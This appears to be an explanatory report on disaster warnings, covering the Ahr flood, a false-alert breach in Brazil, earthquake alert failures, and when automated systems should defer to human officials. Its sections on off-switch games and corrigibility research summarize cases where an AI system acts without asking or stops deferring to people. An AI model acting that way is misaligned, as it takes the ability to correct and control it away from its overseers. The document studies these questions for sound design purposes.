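More than 130 people died when the Ahr, a small tributary of the Rhine in western Germany, flooded its valley on the night of 14 July 2021. Days earlier, the authorities had received notice of serious flooding in the wider region from the European Flood Awareness System (EFAS), an EU service that sends forecasts to national and regional authorities. EFAS used weather forecasts and a conventional river model, so the case is about sharing forecasts, not about AI.

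EFAS sent its first notice for the Rhine basin on 10 July and had sent more than 25 for parts of the Rhine and Meuse basins by 14 July. The notices were right about the region but gave little direct help with the Ahr. At the time, EFAS issued formal notices only for rivers that drain at least 2,000 square kilometres, and the Ahr drains about 900. Forecasters who received the notices still had to work out which side valleys were in danger.

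On the afternoon of 14 July, the state's own flood centre issued a more specific forecast that the gauge at Altenahr would pass 5 metres. The highest level on record there was 3.71 metres. Early in the evening the centre lowered the forecast to about 4 metres, and later raised it again. The district did not order an evacuation until after 11 p.m., hours after the water had entered houses further up the valley. Later estimates put the peak at around 10 metres.

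The district therefore had a forecast well above the record, but it needed to know which streets would be under water at 5 metres. The official flood maps were a poor guide, because they relied on gauge records from the 1940s onwards and left out much larger floods in 1804 and 1910. Even people who understood the forecast perfectly would have been unprepared for 10 metres. But officials who knew that 5 metres was already above the record would still have had a strong reason to move people that afternoon. Slow decisions also contributed to the deaths, as they did in Valencia in 2024, so better messages alone might not have prevented them.

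In CAP, an update supersedes the earlier message, so after the forecast was lowered, a screen might show only the reassuring 4 metres. A forecaster who saw both figures would notice that the estimate had moved by more than a metre within a few hours, a sign of how uncertain it was. Systems that share forecasts should therefore keep earlier values visible and give the reason for each change.

OASIS defines CAP's acknowledgement message as confirming "receipt and acceptance", but software can send one while the office is empty, so it is a poor test of understanding. A more useful reply would name the places the receiver expects to flood and the level at which it will act. The sending centre could then see if a district had overlooked a valley or misread a number. Checking replies from dozens of districts takes staff, so centres would probably have to reserve this for their most serious forecasts.

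### False alerts in Brazil

An alert can also arrive intact but describe a hazard that does not exist. Late on 19 June 2026, phones across Brazil began sounding the alarm for an "extreme alert", the category for imminent danger to life. Many screens showed only the word "misantropia", or misanthropy, and other messages announced an alien attack. The intruder may have used the accounts of two civil defence agents in the northern state of Pará, according to a government document in Correio Braziliense's *Credenciais do Pará emitiram alerta falso* (2026). One account sent alerts to Rio de Janeiro at 23:41 and Curitiba at 23:45, and the other sent the rest between 1:20 and 1:23.

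Officials took the platform offline at about 1:30, almost two hours after the first alert. Bloomberg Government's *Millions in Brazil Get Fake Government Mobile Alert After Hack* (2026) reports that officials traced ten alerts, which had reached millions of people. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Brazil’s emergency alert system* gives an unofficial estimate of 30 million. None of the accounts suggests that AI was involved.

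If the intruder did use valid accounts, a digital signature added by the platform would have been valid too. A signature can prove that a message came from a certain system and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the person who sent it was entitled to. CAP also makes signatures optional. A receiver that cannot verify one must still process the message and should inform the user of the failure. This rule keeps technical faults from blocking genuine warnings, but it also lets some doubtful ones through.

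A territorial limit should have stopped an agent in Pará from alerting Rio, some 2,000 kilometres away. According to the document, there were signs that the platform had not enforced one. After the breach, the ministry planned new passwords, a private network connection and two-factor authentication for the states, according to Correio Braziliense (2026). Those measures make a stolen password much less useful, but the platform must also check each user's area to stop a properly logged-in agent from alerting the wrong state.

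Software could also check whether a forecast or observation supports each extreme alert. TNOnline's *PF investiga possível ataque hacker que emitiu alerta* reports that the government of Paraná, whose capital is Curitiba, had no forecast of severe weather that night. The software would have found no support for the alert and could have prompted a second official to confirm it. It should not block such alerts outright, since a dam can fail in fine weather.

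The false alerts spread beyond the phone network. Google shows CAP messages from authorized agencies in Search and Maps, and it marked the affected regions on Maps as places of potential risk. Sampi's *Google atualiza Maps após exibir alertas falsos da Defesa Civil* reports the company's explanation that its public alerts reflect official data. Brazil's telecoms regulator also said that phone companies only transmit what the civil defence platform sends them. Each company was following a sensible rule, since phone operators shouldn't second-guess flood warnings. But someone who received the strange message and opened Maps to check it could have found it apparently confirmed, even though both alerts came from the same source, as happens when two agencies relay the same model's output.

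Google updated Maps on the Saturday and warned that the correction might take time to reach every user. The other channels needed their own corrections. In August, slides from the Secretaria Nacional de Proteção e Defesa Civil (2026) listed text messages, cell broadcast, social media, digital television, Google, radio and WhatsApp as outlets for the platform. Cell broadcast is particularly hard to correct because it sends a message to every phone within reach of chosen masts, without a list of recipients. A later correction reaches whoever is in the area at that moment and misses people who have left.

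São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro and Paraná each announced that they had not sent the alert. These denials helped people who looked for them, but software needs a cancellation that refers to the original message. Shutting the platform down prevented more false alerts but also removed the most direct way to withdraw the earlier ones. A warning authority therefore needs a separate, protected way to send cancellations, and a list of every outlet that should confirm it has removed the alert.

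### How early to share an uncertain forecast

The Ahr flood is a reason to give more officials early access to forecasts. Institutions can do this and still limit who can send alerts, as the Brazilian breach gives them reason to do, if reading and sending require separate accounts. When the Brazilian platform returned on 21 June, only the national centre could send alerts, and states had to ask it to send them. This protected the public from alerts sent with stolen state passwords, but in a flash flood the extra request could delay an alert by crucial minutes.

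Early forecasts can leak, and CAP's "Restricted" label does not prevent anyone from forwarding a message. On the hypothetical river described earlier, no flood followed 54 of the 60 forecasts of a 10% chance. Headlines about each one would undermine the single official voice and exhaust the public's patience. But holding back every 10% forecast would withhold notice of the six floods that did occur.

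Some preparations are cheap enough to be worth making even when the probability of a disaster is low. If calling in extra staff costs a hundredth of the loss it would avert, the threshold under the rule from the first section is a 1% probability. Officials can also test pumps and unlock shelters without alarming anyone. An agency could also routinely publish low probabilities, which would leave fewer unpublished forecasts to leak and help people learn what a 10% forecast means. But it would have to keep its forecasts clearly distinct from its warnings.

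Privacy is a smaller problem for rainfall forecasts than for systems that use phone locations or lists of disabled residents. An agency can often share a result instead of the data behind it, such as the number of people in each district instead of their movements. A tsunami project listed by ITU also shares products derived from its data, because export rules restrict some real-time data from navigation satellites. Without the original data, the receiver cannot repeat the analysis and has to trust whoever did it, so a record of the method and its known errors becomes more important.

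Sending every forecast update to every institution would make the important ones easy to miss. Italy's fire service already exchanges about 25,000 CAP messages a day among its control rooms, far more than any one person could read. ITU describes an Indian system that joins forecasting, authorizing and disseminating agencies on one platform and reduces manual work. That should speed up warnings, but it also leaves fewer points at which someone might notice an absurd one. A better rule for forecasts is to send a new message when the probability crosses a level the receiver has chosen, when an important input fails, or when independent models begin to disagree. If a district would evacuate its hospital at a 5% chance of flooding, the forecasting centre should notify it at 5%, even if the centre itself considers the flood unlikely.

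## What deference means and when a system should wait for a human

Suppose the forecasting centre notifies Millbrook of a 5% chance of flooding. The duty officer replies that the chance is closer to 1%, because the council cleared the culvert under Mill Lane last week, and decides not to evacuate the hospital. The system could defer to the officer about what is true by lowering its estimate to 1%, or about what to do by keeping its estimate at 5% and leaving the evacuation decision to the officer.

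Adopting a person's estimate and leaving a decision to that person need different reasons. A system should adopt a person's estimate when that person has evidence the model lacks, such as the state of the culvert. A mayor's rank is not evidence about a river, so it should not give the mayor's estimate extra weight. Rank does matter to the decision about the hospital, because the law assigns that decision to someone whether or not they forecast well. The kind of deference that matters most for warnings is therefore leaving a decision to a human authority, even when the system's own estimate points the other way.

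Engineers also use "deferral" to mean that software handles the easy cases and passes the hard ones to a person. This divides the work by skill, which has little to do with authority. A university hydrologist may be the best person to make a hard forecast but have no legal power to issue a public warning, and the official who has that power may forecast no better than the model.

Software that mixed up the estimate and the decision would make the records unreliable. If it overwrote 5% with 1% each time an officer declined to warn, the forecast and the decision would always agree, and nobody could later check which had been right. Other agencies would also receive the officer's decision labelled as a forecast. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, argue that human forecasters who publish probabilities should likewise give their best estimate, and that any allowance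 for how the public will react belongs in the decision.

### The cost-loss rule

The simplest rule for that decision, given in the first section, is to warn when the chance of the hazard, *p*, is greater than *C/L*, the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avert. Roulston and Smith apply it to Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers who run up the hill for an hour lose about $60 worth of work, and a wolf would eat about $600 worth of sheep, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. As many as nine in ten of his shouts could then be false alarms, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

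A warning office can test a threshold on its past forecasts. The Australian weather research centre CAWCR gives the average expense as (hits × *C* + false alarms × *C* + misses × *L*) / *N*, where *C* is the cost of acting, *L* is the loss from a miss and *N* is the number of forecasts. On the hypothetical river in the first section, with *C* = 1 and *L* = 20, the total expense is 100 if the official warns at a 10% chance, 160 at 40% and 370 at 80%. If *C* rises to 6 while the forecasts and floods stay the same, warning at 40% becomes the cheapest policy, at 360, compared with 600 at 10% and 420 at 80%.

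People also disagree about *C* and *L*, which affects whether human review helps. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) works through an example with rain forecasts for the English county of Devon. It uses one table of losses for a typical resident and another for a forecaster who worries about embarrassment. A red warning on a day with hardly any rain counts as a loss of 25 points for the resident and 70 for the forecaster. Given the same probabilities, minimizing expected loss leads to red warnings in the three heaviest of eight forecast categories with the resident's table and in none with the forecaster's.

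Both tables are hypothetical, so they don't measure how timid real forecasters are. But they show how an honest and competent reviewer could make residents worse off. An officer who expects blame for false alarms will stop some warnings that the people at risk would have wanted. Before a system waits for a human, the institution and that person should agree on whose losses the decision is meant to reduce.

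### Learning to defer

A branch of machine learning studies how to divide cases between a model and a person according to their skill. The older approach, rejection learning, lets a model decline to answer when its confidence is too low, and applies the same penalty to every refusal. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) pointed out that somebody still has to answer the case, and that this person may do worse than the model. Their example is a program that often fails to recognize a rare type of melanoma without pigment. Under rejection learning, the program passes such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even less accurate on them, the program should answer despite its low confidence. Madras and colleagues called their alternative "learning to defer" and proved that it is equivalent to rejection learning if the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

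In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show that if the only goal is to get as many answers right as possible, a system should defer exactly when its best answer is no more likely to be right than the expert's. To train such a system, engineers add "defer" to the model's possible answers. Each training example contains the case, the correct answer and the expert's answer, and the training rewards "defer" when the expert was right. Engineers train the model to answer and to defer at the same time, so they can fit a small model mainly to the cases the expert gets wrong.

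The rivers and percentages below are invented to show how the condition works.

| River | Model right | Forecaster right | Who should make the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with many gauges | 92% | 88% | Model |
| Small and steep | 65% | 80% | Forecaster |
| Small, below a recent wildfire | 55% | 50% | Model |

Rejection learning with a cut-off of 70% would send the forecasts for both small rivers to the forecaster. Learning to defer leaves the river below the wildfire to the model, but 55% is barely better than a coin toss, so the office should look for a third source of evidence.

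Asking a human also takes time and attention. Mozannar and Sontag allow for a penalty on each referral, and *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) includes a fixed penalty in its definition of the problem. If the penalty for consulting the forecaster equals 20 percentage points of accuracy, the forecaster's 80% accuracy on the steep river counts as only 60%, and the model should keep that case too.

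These methods don't transfer easily to disasters. If all errors count equally, a missed flood is no worse than a false alarm, so a warning office would need the more general version of the method, which can give errors different weights. Training also requires records of experts' decisions in similar cases, which are scarce for extreme floods. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on everyday images, offensive language and chest X-rays. Madras and colleagues used partly artificial data because records of real decisions were hard to obtain. They suggest pooling decisions from many people, which might help a flood service that has handled few severe floods.

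The expert's error rate also varies more than the basic method assumes. One junior forecaster at 3 a.m. with forty drafts waiting has a different error rate from a full team at noon. Later research addresses parts of this problem. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with a changing set of available experts, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites methods for controlling each expert's workload and for handling time series whose behaviour changes.

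### When review is worth the delay

Learning to defer can include a penalty for referring a case to a person, but in a disaster that penalty depends on how fast the hazard is moving. A derivation shows when human review is worth the delay. It assumes that the system has already produced a warning and can either issue it immediately or hold it for a reviewer.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
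|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the hazard occurs | Varies |
| *L* | Loss that a prompt warning averts | 100 |
| *C* | Cost of a false alarm | 10 |
| *d* | Share of *L* lost because review delays the warning | Varies |
| *r* | Share of false alarms that the reviewer stops | 0.8 |
| *m* | Share of true warnings that the reviewer wrongly stops | 0.02 |

In the cost-loss rule, people paid *C* on every warning. Here *C* covers false alarms only, and *L* is what a true warning saves after the cost of acting on it. Issuing the warning at once has an expected value of

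*pL* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

With review, a true warning gets through with probability 1 − *m* and then averts only the share 1 − *d* of the loss, while a share 1 − *r* of the false alarms still goes out. The expected value is

*p*(1 − *m*)(1 − *d*)*L* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*C*.

Subtracting the second from the first shows that automatic issue is better when

*pL*[1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *d*)] > (1 − *p*)*rC*.

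The left side is the protection people lose through review, and the right side is the harm from false alarms that review prevents. The numbers in the next table are illustrative.

| Hazard | *p* | *d* | Protection lost through review | False-alarm cost saved | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 0.9 | 1 | 90 | 0.8 | Issue at once |
| Slow river flood | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 4 | Review |
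| Flash flood | 0.5 | 0.3 | 15.7 | 4 | Issue at once |

The earthquake result matches what real earthquake systems already do. The two floods are equally likely and do equal damage, and differ only in how much of the avertable loss becomes unavoidable during a delay. At a 50% chance, review stops being worthwhile once the delay makes about 6% of that loss unavoidable. If each minute of delay made half a percent unavoidable, the reviewer would have about twelve minutes.

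The reviewer's mistakes matter even when there is no delay. When the chance of a flood is 50%, a reviewer who wrongly stops more than 8% of true warnings does more harm than good, even if they catch false alarms at the assumed rate, because each missed flood does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. The time allowed also affects how good the review is. In experiments described in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), people disagreed with an AI's wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. An office that cuts review to a few seconds to reduce *d* will probably reduce *r* as well, and may still have a delay but very little checking.

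The same formulas give the probabilities at which a system should stay quiet, ask, or issue the warning itself.

| Hazard | Do nothing below | Ask a reviewer between | Issue at once above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow river flood (*d* = 0.01) | 2% | 2% and 73% | 73% |
| Flash flood (*d* = 0.3) | 3% | 3% and 20% | 20% |
| Earthquake (*d* = 1) | 9% | Never | 9% |

These limits assume that the reviewer judges cases equally well at every probability and that reviewing takes no time from other work. If it does take time from other work, the office should ask about fewer of the 3% cases. The table is still a better starting point than reviewing everything or nothing, because it focuses review on the cases where a person is most likely to improve the outcome.

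### Who may decide for other people

Even if the calculation favours automatic warnings when the chance of a flash flood is above 20%, that doesn't give a company the right to connect its flood model to Millbrook's phones. An order to evacuate closes shops, separates farmers from their animals and ties up ambulances that other people need. The people affected can reasonably ask who had the right to impose this on them, and how to challenge or remove that person. Forecasting better than the mayor doesn't give a hydrologist the mayor's authority, and it doesn't give a model that authority either. This argument from legitimacy would apply even if the model made fewer mistakes than any official.

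An authority can exercise its right to decide without approving each message, which addresses the objection that respect for an office is a poor reason to let people drown. Millbrook's council could approve a rule in the spring that allows the system to send a fixed text to three named streets whenever the chance of a flash flood passes 20%. The councillors would have time to argue about *L* and *C*, hear from residents and publish their reasons, and they could withdraw the rule later. The council would set the threshold because it has the legitimate authority to do so, and the delay calculation would help it decide whether a person should review each warning.

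Approval given in advance covers only the conditions the council had in mind when it approved the rule, perhaps a working upper gauge and an open road to the school. If the gauge fails or the road is closed, the approval no longer applies, and the system should go back to asking before it acts.

It is harder to settle whether legitimacy matters apart from good results. Someone who values official approval only because officials usually decide well would have to give it up once a system had proved better. But people who believe they have a right to be governed by those who answer to them would accept some loss of accuracy, within limits, to keep that right. People on either side should agree that the case for requiring official approval is stronger for orders than for information. An evacuation enforced by the police needs much more authority behind it than a flood map that residents may ignore.

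Users' consent could replace official approval for some messages. Economou and colleagues suggest an online service in which users enter their own losses once and then receive warnings tailored to them by text message. A farmer with cattle on the flood plain could ask to be warned whenever the chance of flooding reaches 5%, and a neighbour in an upstairs flat only when it reaches 60%. This works when each person's choice mostly affects that person, but not for decisions such as closing the main road or opening a floodgate, which affect the whole town.

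### Unequal harm, lost trust and doubtful probabilities

Adding up losses can hide who is harmed by a delay. Suppose that 95% of the loss a warning could prevent falls on residents who can leave on foot or by car, and that waiting for review makes 1% of their share unpreventable. The other 5% falls on people who need an ambulance or a wheelchair-accessible bus, and waiting makes 60% of their share unpreventable. The average loss from delay is about 4%, below the 6% limit for a flood with an even chance of happening, so the rule favours review for everyone. Disabled residents would then lose most of their protection to spare the town some false alarms. It would be better to alert the care home and the bus drivers at once and hold only the public message for review.

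A reviewer's mistakes can also fall mainly on one group. Madras and colleagues argue that when a human decision-maker is biased against a group and the model is less biased, the model should refer fewer of that group's cases to the human. A flood service would have to check both the forecaster and the model for bias, since an informal settlement without gauges may be missing from the forecaster's experience and the model's training data.

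False alarms may also make people ignore the next warning, an effect that neither rule includes. Roulston and Smith add this effect to the cost-loss rule by assuming that fewer people comply as the warning threshold falls. In their simplest version, all forecast probabilities are equally common, the share of people who comply equals the threshold, and acting costs little compared with the possible loss. The best threshold is then about 58%, far above *C/L*. At the time, the UK Met Office was using a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather.

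That match is suggestive, but the compliance formula is an assumption, and Roulston and Smith describe the real relationship as poorly understood. They also modeled a case that may be closer to extreme weather, in which confident forecasts are rare and the public is very impatient with false alarms. In that case, raising the threshold saved less than 5% of the expected cost. Economou and colleagues cite an argument that false alarms need not destroy trust if people understand why they happened. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* accounts for declining trust when comparing physics-based and data-driven forecasts from ECMWF, and lets the cost-loss ratio vary between users.

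Lost trust makes *C* larger in the delay rule. For the flash flood, *C* would have to rise from 10 to about 39 before review became the better choice. An official who thinks one false alarm does four times its immediate damage once lost trust is counted therefore has a reason to wait, but should be able to explain where that figure comes from.

The forecast probability may be wrong. Forecasting centres often run a weather model many times with slightly different starting conditions. The Met Office tool that Economou and colleagues examined used the share of runs with heavy rain as the probability of heavy rain. In the Devon data, this method overstated the probability of the heaviest category, and a simple correction based on past forecasts reduced losses. Even a forecast that is well calibrated on average may not be good enough for a particular decision. *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from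 a Decision Maker's Perspective* (2025) examines how far good calibration carries over to decisions in farming, civil protection and renewable energy, for both physics-based and machine-learned forecasts.

Uncertainty about a probability is a reason to wait only if resolving it could change the decision. If the chance of a flash flood is between 30% and 70%, the system should issue the warning, because the whole range is above the 20% limit. If a slow flood's chance is between 60% and 85%, the range crosses the 73% limit, but the two options have almost the same value near that limit, so a mistake there does little harm. The dangerous case is a river level far above any in the training data, because the true chance of a flood might then be almost anything. A reviewer who can see the river through a camera at the bridge could then contribute far more than one who has only the model's output.

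### The off-switch game

A system may be unsure what people want as well as what the river will do, and this gives it a separate reason to wait. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple model of a robot and a human. The robot may act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human allow it or switch the robot off. Both want what is best for the human, but only the human knows how good the action is. The game is useful here because it shows when asking has value, even though present flood software doesn't try to protect its own off switch.

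Let *U* be the value of the action to the human, with doing nothing worth zero. Acting at once is worth the average of *U*. A rational human allows the action only when *U* is positive, so waiting for the human is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is at least as much as acting at once or doing nothing. If the robot thinks *U* could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

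For example, a system might draft an evacuation order for a village on the night of its main market. In this illustration, the order has a 70% chance of leaving the villagers 10 points better off, given everything they care about, and a 30% chance of leaving them 10 points worse off. Sending the order has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points. Asking an official who knows the villagers' wishes has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7 points, because the official stops the order whenever it would do harm.

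The advantage of asking shrinks if the official makes mistakes. If the official judges correctly 80% of the time, whether or not the order is welcome, the value of asking falls to 5. At 70% it is 4, the same as sending the order without asking, and below 70% the system does better by not asking. The advantage also depends on how confident the system is. If it were 95% sure that the order was welcome, sending it would be worth 9, while asking the official who is right 80% of the time would be worth only 7.5.

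Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. They also warn against making a system more uncertain than the evidence justifies, because it then does little useful work. An overconfident system is hard to correct. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that a system without uncertainty will not keep deferring to people with limited powers of reasoning.

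A perfectly rational official may still lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows how this affects deference, using the example of an assistant that deletes files. The user reasons perfectly and knows which of two operating systems the computer runs, but only the assistant knows which of the two its program suits. The program for the new system crashes the old one, while the program for the old system merely fails on the new one. If the assistant always asks before running its program, the average result is 1 point. If it runs the fairly harmless program without asking and asks only about the risky one, the average is 1.75.

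In a warning office, the system and the official often know different things. The system has the gauge readings, and the official knows that the shelter is locked. Garber and colleagues prove that the system can always wait without loss if the official has all the relevant information the system has, and never needs to wait if the system has all the relevant information the official has. Sending the readings along with the request can't worsen the best achievable result, but it may not strengthen the case for waiting. In some of their examples, the system should wait less often when the human is better informed, because the two can then divide the decisions differently. An office that wants a person to approve every evacuation therefore has to require that approval rather than rely on better information to bring it about.

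These results also assume that the system asks only once and that asking takes no time. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* shows that an assistant that shares the human's aims may act without asking when each question takes up someone's time, as the delay rule would also suggest. It recommends giving the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without switching the system off. A flood officer could then hold one message while the forecasts continue.

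Researchers disagree about how much a system should obey a person who is sometimes wrong. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot that correctly infers what an imperfect human wants can always do better than one that follows orders literally. This advantage depends on the inference being right, and they suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience. Carey, whose reply to the off-switch game is summarized in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper*, wants obedience to a shutdown command to depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that engineers have verified.

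For warnings, such a module could be a gate that holds every evacuation message until an authorized person signs it or a rule approved in advance applies. The gate would work the same way whether the model estimated the chance of a flood at 30% or 99%, so an overconfident model could not bypass the official. It would also hold back a correct warning if the official was mistaken, so the authority should decide beforehand which hazards develop too quickly for the gate.

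## Automatic warnings that leave no time for human approval

Earthquakes develop too quickly for anyone to approve each warning. An earthquake sends out P waves, which travel at about 6 kilometres per second and usually do little damage, and S waves, which travel at about 3.5 kilometres per second and shake the ground harder. A warning system detects the P waves near the source and sends a message that overtakes the S waves. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* (Marcou, Lux and colleagues, 2025) calculates a user's warning time as the S wave's arrival time minus both the time the system takes to issue the alert and the time the network takes to deliver it.

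In December 2024 a magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck 63 kilometres east of Carson City, Nevada. ShakeAlert, the early warning system the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington, issued its first message 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began, according to ShakeAlert (2024). The S waves took about 18 seconds to reach Carson City, so people there had less than two seconds of warning, before counting any delay in delivery. A town 100 kilometres from the epicentre would have had about 12 seconds. People take a median of 9 seconds to drop to the floor, get under cover and hold on, so if a seismologist had spent five seconds checking the alert, people in that town would have had too little time. Under the delay rule, review would remove nearly all of the warning's benefit.

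People can still control such a system by choosing its thresholds and testing it beforehand, monitoring it and correcting its mistakes while it runs, and investigating afterwards. Two failures show how much this oversight can achieve. In 2023 Google's phone-based system sent almost none of its loudest alerts for a devastating earthquake in Türkiye, and in 2025 ShakeAlert warned of an earthquake in Nevada that never happened.

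### How Android phones detect an earthquake

Google's system, Android Earthquake Alerts, uses the phone's accelerometer, the sensor used to rotate the screen. According to *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, a study from Google by Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026), a phone that is plugged in and lying still checks the accelerometer's readings for the sudden change that a P or S wave would cause. If it detects one, it sends the readings and an approximate location to Google's servers. A single report could come from somebody bumping the table, so the servers compare the times and places of many reports with the pattern an earthquake would produce, and declare an earthquake once the match is close enough. They then estimate its location, starting time and magnitude, and revise the estimates as more phones report.

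Magnitude measures the size of the earthquake, so the software must also estimate how strongly each place will shake. It uses the Modified Mercalli Intensity (MMI) scale, on which 3 is weak shaking, 5 is moderate and 8 is severe. If the estimated magnitude is above 4.5, people in places with an expected intensity of 3 or 4 get a "Be Aware" alert, which resembles an ordinary notification and does not override a phone's Do Not Disturb setting. Where the expected intensity is 5 or more, they get a "Take Action" alert, which fills the screen and makes a loud noise even when Do Not Disturb is on.

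In April 2025 a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck under the Sea of Marmara, near Istanbul. A few hundred phones had reported it within 5.3 seconds. The first estimate, magnitude 4.8, was high enough for a Be Aware alert. Less than four seconds later the estimate reached 5.0 and the first Take Action alert went out. The last alert, based on an estimate of 6.0, went out 17 seconds after the earthquake began.

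Google's earthquake alert system seems to be mostly conventional software, though some descriptions call it AI. According to The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed*, it relies on classic signal-processing rules, and Google is now adding AI forecasting models. EPIC, one of the programs behind ShakeAlert, is also conventional software. None of the accounts of the two failures blames machine learning.

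*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) evaluated three years of operation of Android's earthquake alert system. The system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month and sent alerts for about 60 of them, some 18 million alerts a month across 98 countries. The number of people with access to earthquake early warning grew from about 250 million in 2019 to 2.5 billion by 2025, largely because of Android, according to Stogaitis's *Android Earthquake Alerts* (2025).

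Stogaitis, a Google engineer, also reports that the median error of the first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. Because magnitude is logarithmic, an error of 0.50 means the estimate of the energy released is off by a factor of more than five, and an error of 0.25 by a factor of about 2.4. That is a large improvement, but the biggest earthquakes make up such a tiny share of the total that errors in estimating them barely affect the median.

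Many alerts also arrive late. In the feedback that Stogaitis and colleagues collected, 36% of people received the alert before the shaking, 28% during it and 23% afterwards. An alert during the shaking can still help in a very large earthquake, because the strongest motion may come more than half a minute after the first S waves.

### The missed warnings in Türkiye

At 4:17 a.m. on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Türkiye. A magnitude 7.5 earthquake followed about nine hours later, and the two killed more than 55,000 people. Google's system was running that morning but estimated the first earthquake at only 4.5 to 4.9, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.9.

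Because the estimate was so low, Google sent only 469 Take Action alerts. About half a million people received a Be Aware alert, which was of little use to anyone asleep with their phone on Do Not Disturb. For the second earthquake, Google sent 8,158 Take Action alerts and just under four million Be Aware alerts.

Google's researchers later changed the algorithm and reran the first earthquake through it. The new version produced 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts. People within 98 miles (158 kilometres) of the epicentre could have had up to 35 seconds of warning. The simulation does not show how many of them would have survived, since some would have had only a few seconds to leave a building that was about to collapse. It is also a weak test of the new algorithm, because the researchers had already studied that earthquake.

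Google gave three causes for the failure, according to The Decoder. The software analysed too short a stretch of data to register the earthquake's full strength, and too many phones supplied unreliable readings because people had moved or dropped them. The system's own weaker alerts also made phones vibrate, which disturbed the sensors measuring the earthquake. Google says it has fixed all three problems.

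A different phone network did better in the same earthquake. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* describes Earthquake Network, an app that people install voluntarily. Its longest warning was 58 seconds, though we can't tell from a maximum how many users had a useful warning. The result suggests that Google's main problem was how it processed the readings, since both networks used ordinary phones.

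Google took more than two years to publish what had gone wrong. In 2023 it told the BBC that the system had "performed well". It also claimed that its alert had gone to millions of people before the first earthquake, according to PreventionWeb's *Google alert failed to warn people of Turkey earthquake*. BBC reporters spoke to hundreds of people in three cities and found nobody who had received it. The figures Google published with the *Science* article in July 2025 add up to about half a million alerts for that earthquake, so its original claim was wrong. Before that article, a government deciding how far to rely on the system could not have known that its loudest alert had almost completely failed in the largest earthquake it had detected.

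According to Google's own analysis, Be Aware alerts performed well during the April 2025 earthquake near Istanbul. Mousavi and colleagues estimate that 90% of people in the area of weak or stronger shaking could have received a correct alert in time if they had a working Android phone, with a median warning of 56 seconds.

The Take Action alerts again mostly failed. About eight million people experienced at least moderate shaking, the level at which Google means to send this loud alert. Only 1% of them were in places that received it, and it arrived there 7 to 18 seconds after the moderate shaking began. The magnitude estimate stopped at 6.0, which was only slightly too low but made the alert area too small to cover the inland places that shook hardest. Most of these people had already received a Be Aware alert, and many would have noticed it because the earthquake struck at lunchtime. Mousavi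 and colleagues acknowledge that those alerts would have woken few people at four in the morning.

### The Nevada earthquake that never happened

Just after 8 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City that had not happened. It predicted moderate shaking there within about 7 seconds and light shaking in Reno within 12 (ShakeAlert, 2025). Phones sounded the alarm as far away as San Francisco.

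ShakeAlert normally needs readings from at least four stations before it issues an alert, so that one faulty instrument cannot trigger it. In this case it had readings from five stations, all of them false. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces three to faulty communications between Reno and the system's data centres, the fourth to a broken seismometer, and the fifth to local noise picked up by a station in an urban area.

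The four-station rule protects the public well only if the stations fail independently. Suppose each station has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false reading at a given moment. If the stations are independent, the chance that all four are wrong at once is one in a trillion. If three of them share a communications link that also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, all four are wrong whenever the link and the fourth station fail together, and the chance rises to one in a million. The software in effect counted three readings from one fault as three separate pieces of evidence, much as an official might count two agencies' warnings as separate when both come from the same flood model.

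USGS had staff on watch around the clock. After the alert went out, they checked the data, concluded that it was false and had it removed from the agency's web pages, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). USGS also announced on X that it had cancelled the alerts. Graff (2025), in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, reports that the earthquake disappeared from the website moments after phones buzzed, but an automatic summary that ShakeAlert produced five minutes after the first message still listed it. Five minutes is quick for an investigation, but people in Carson City would have had only 7 seconds.

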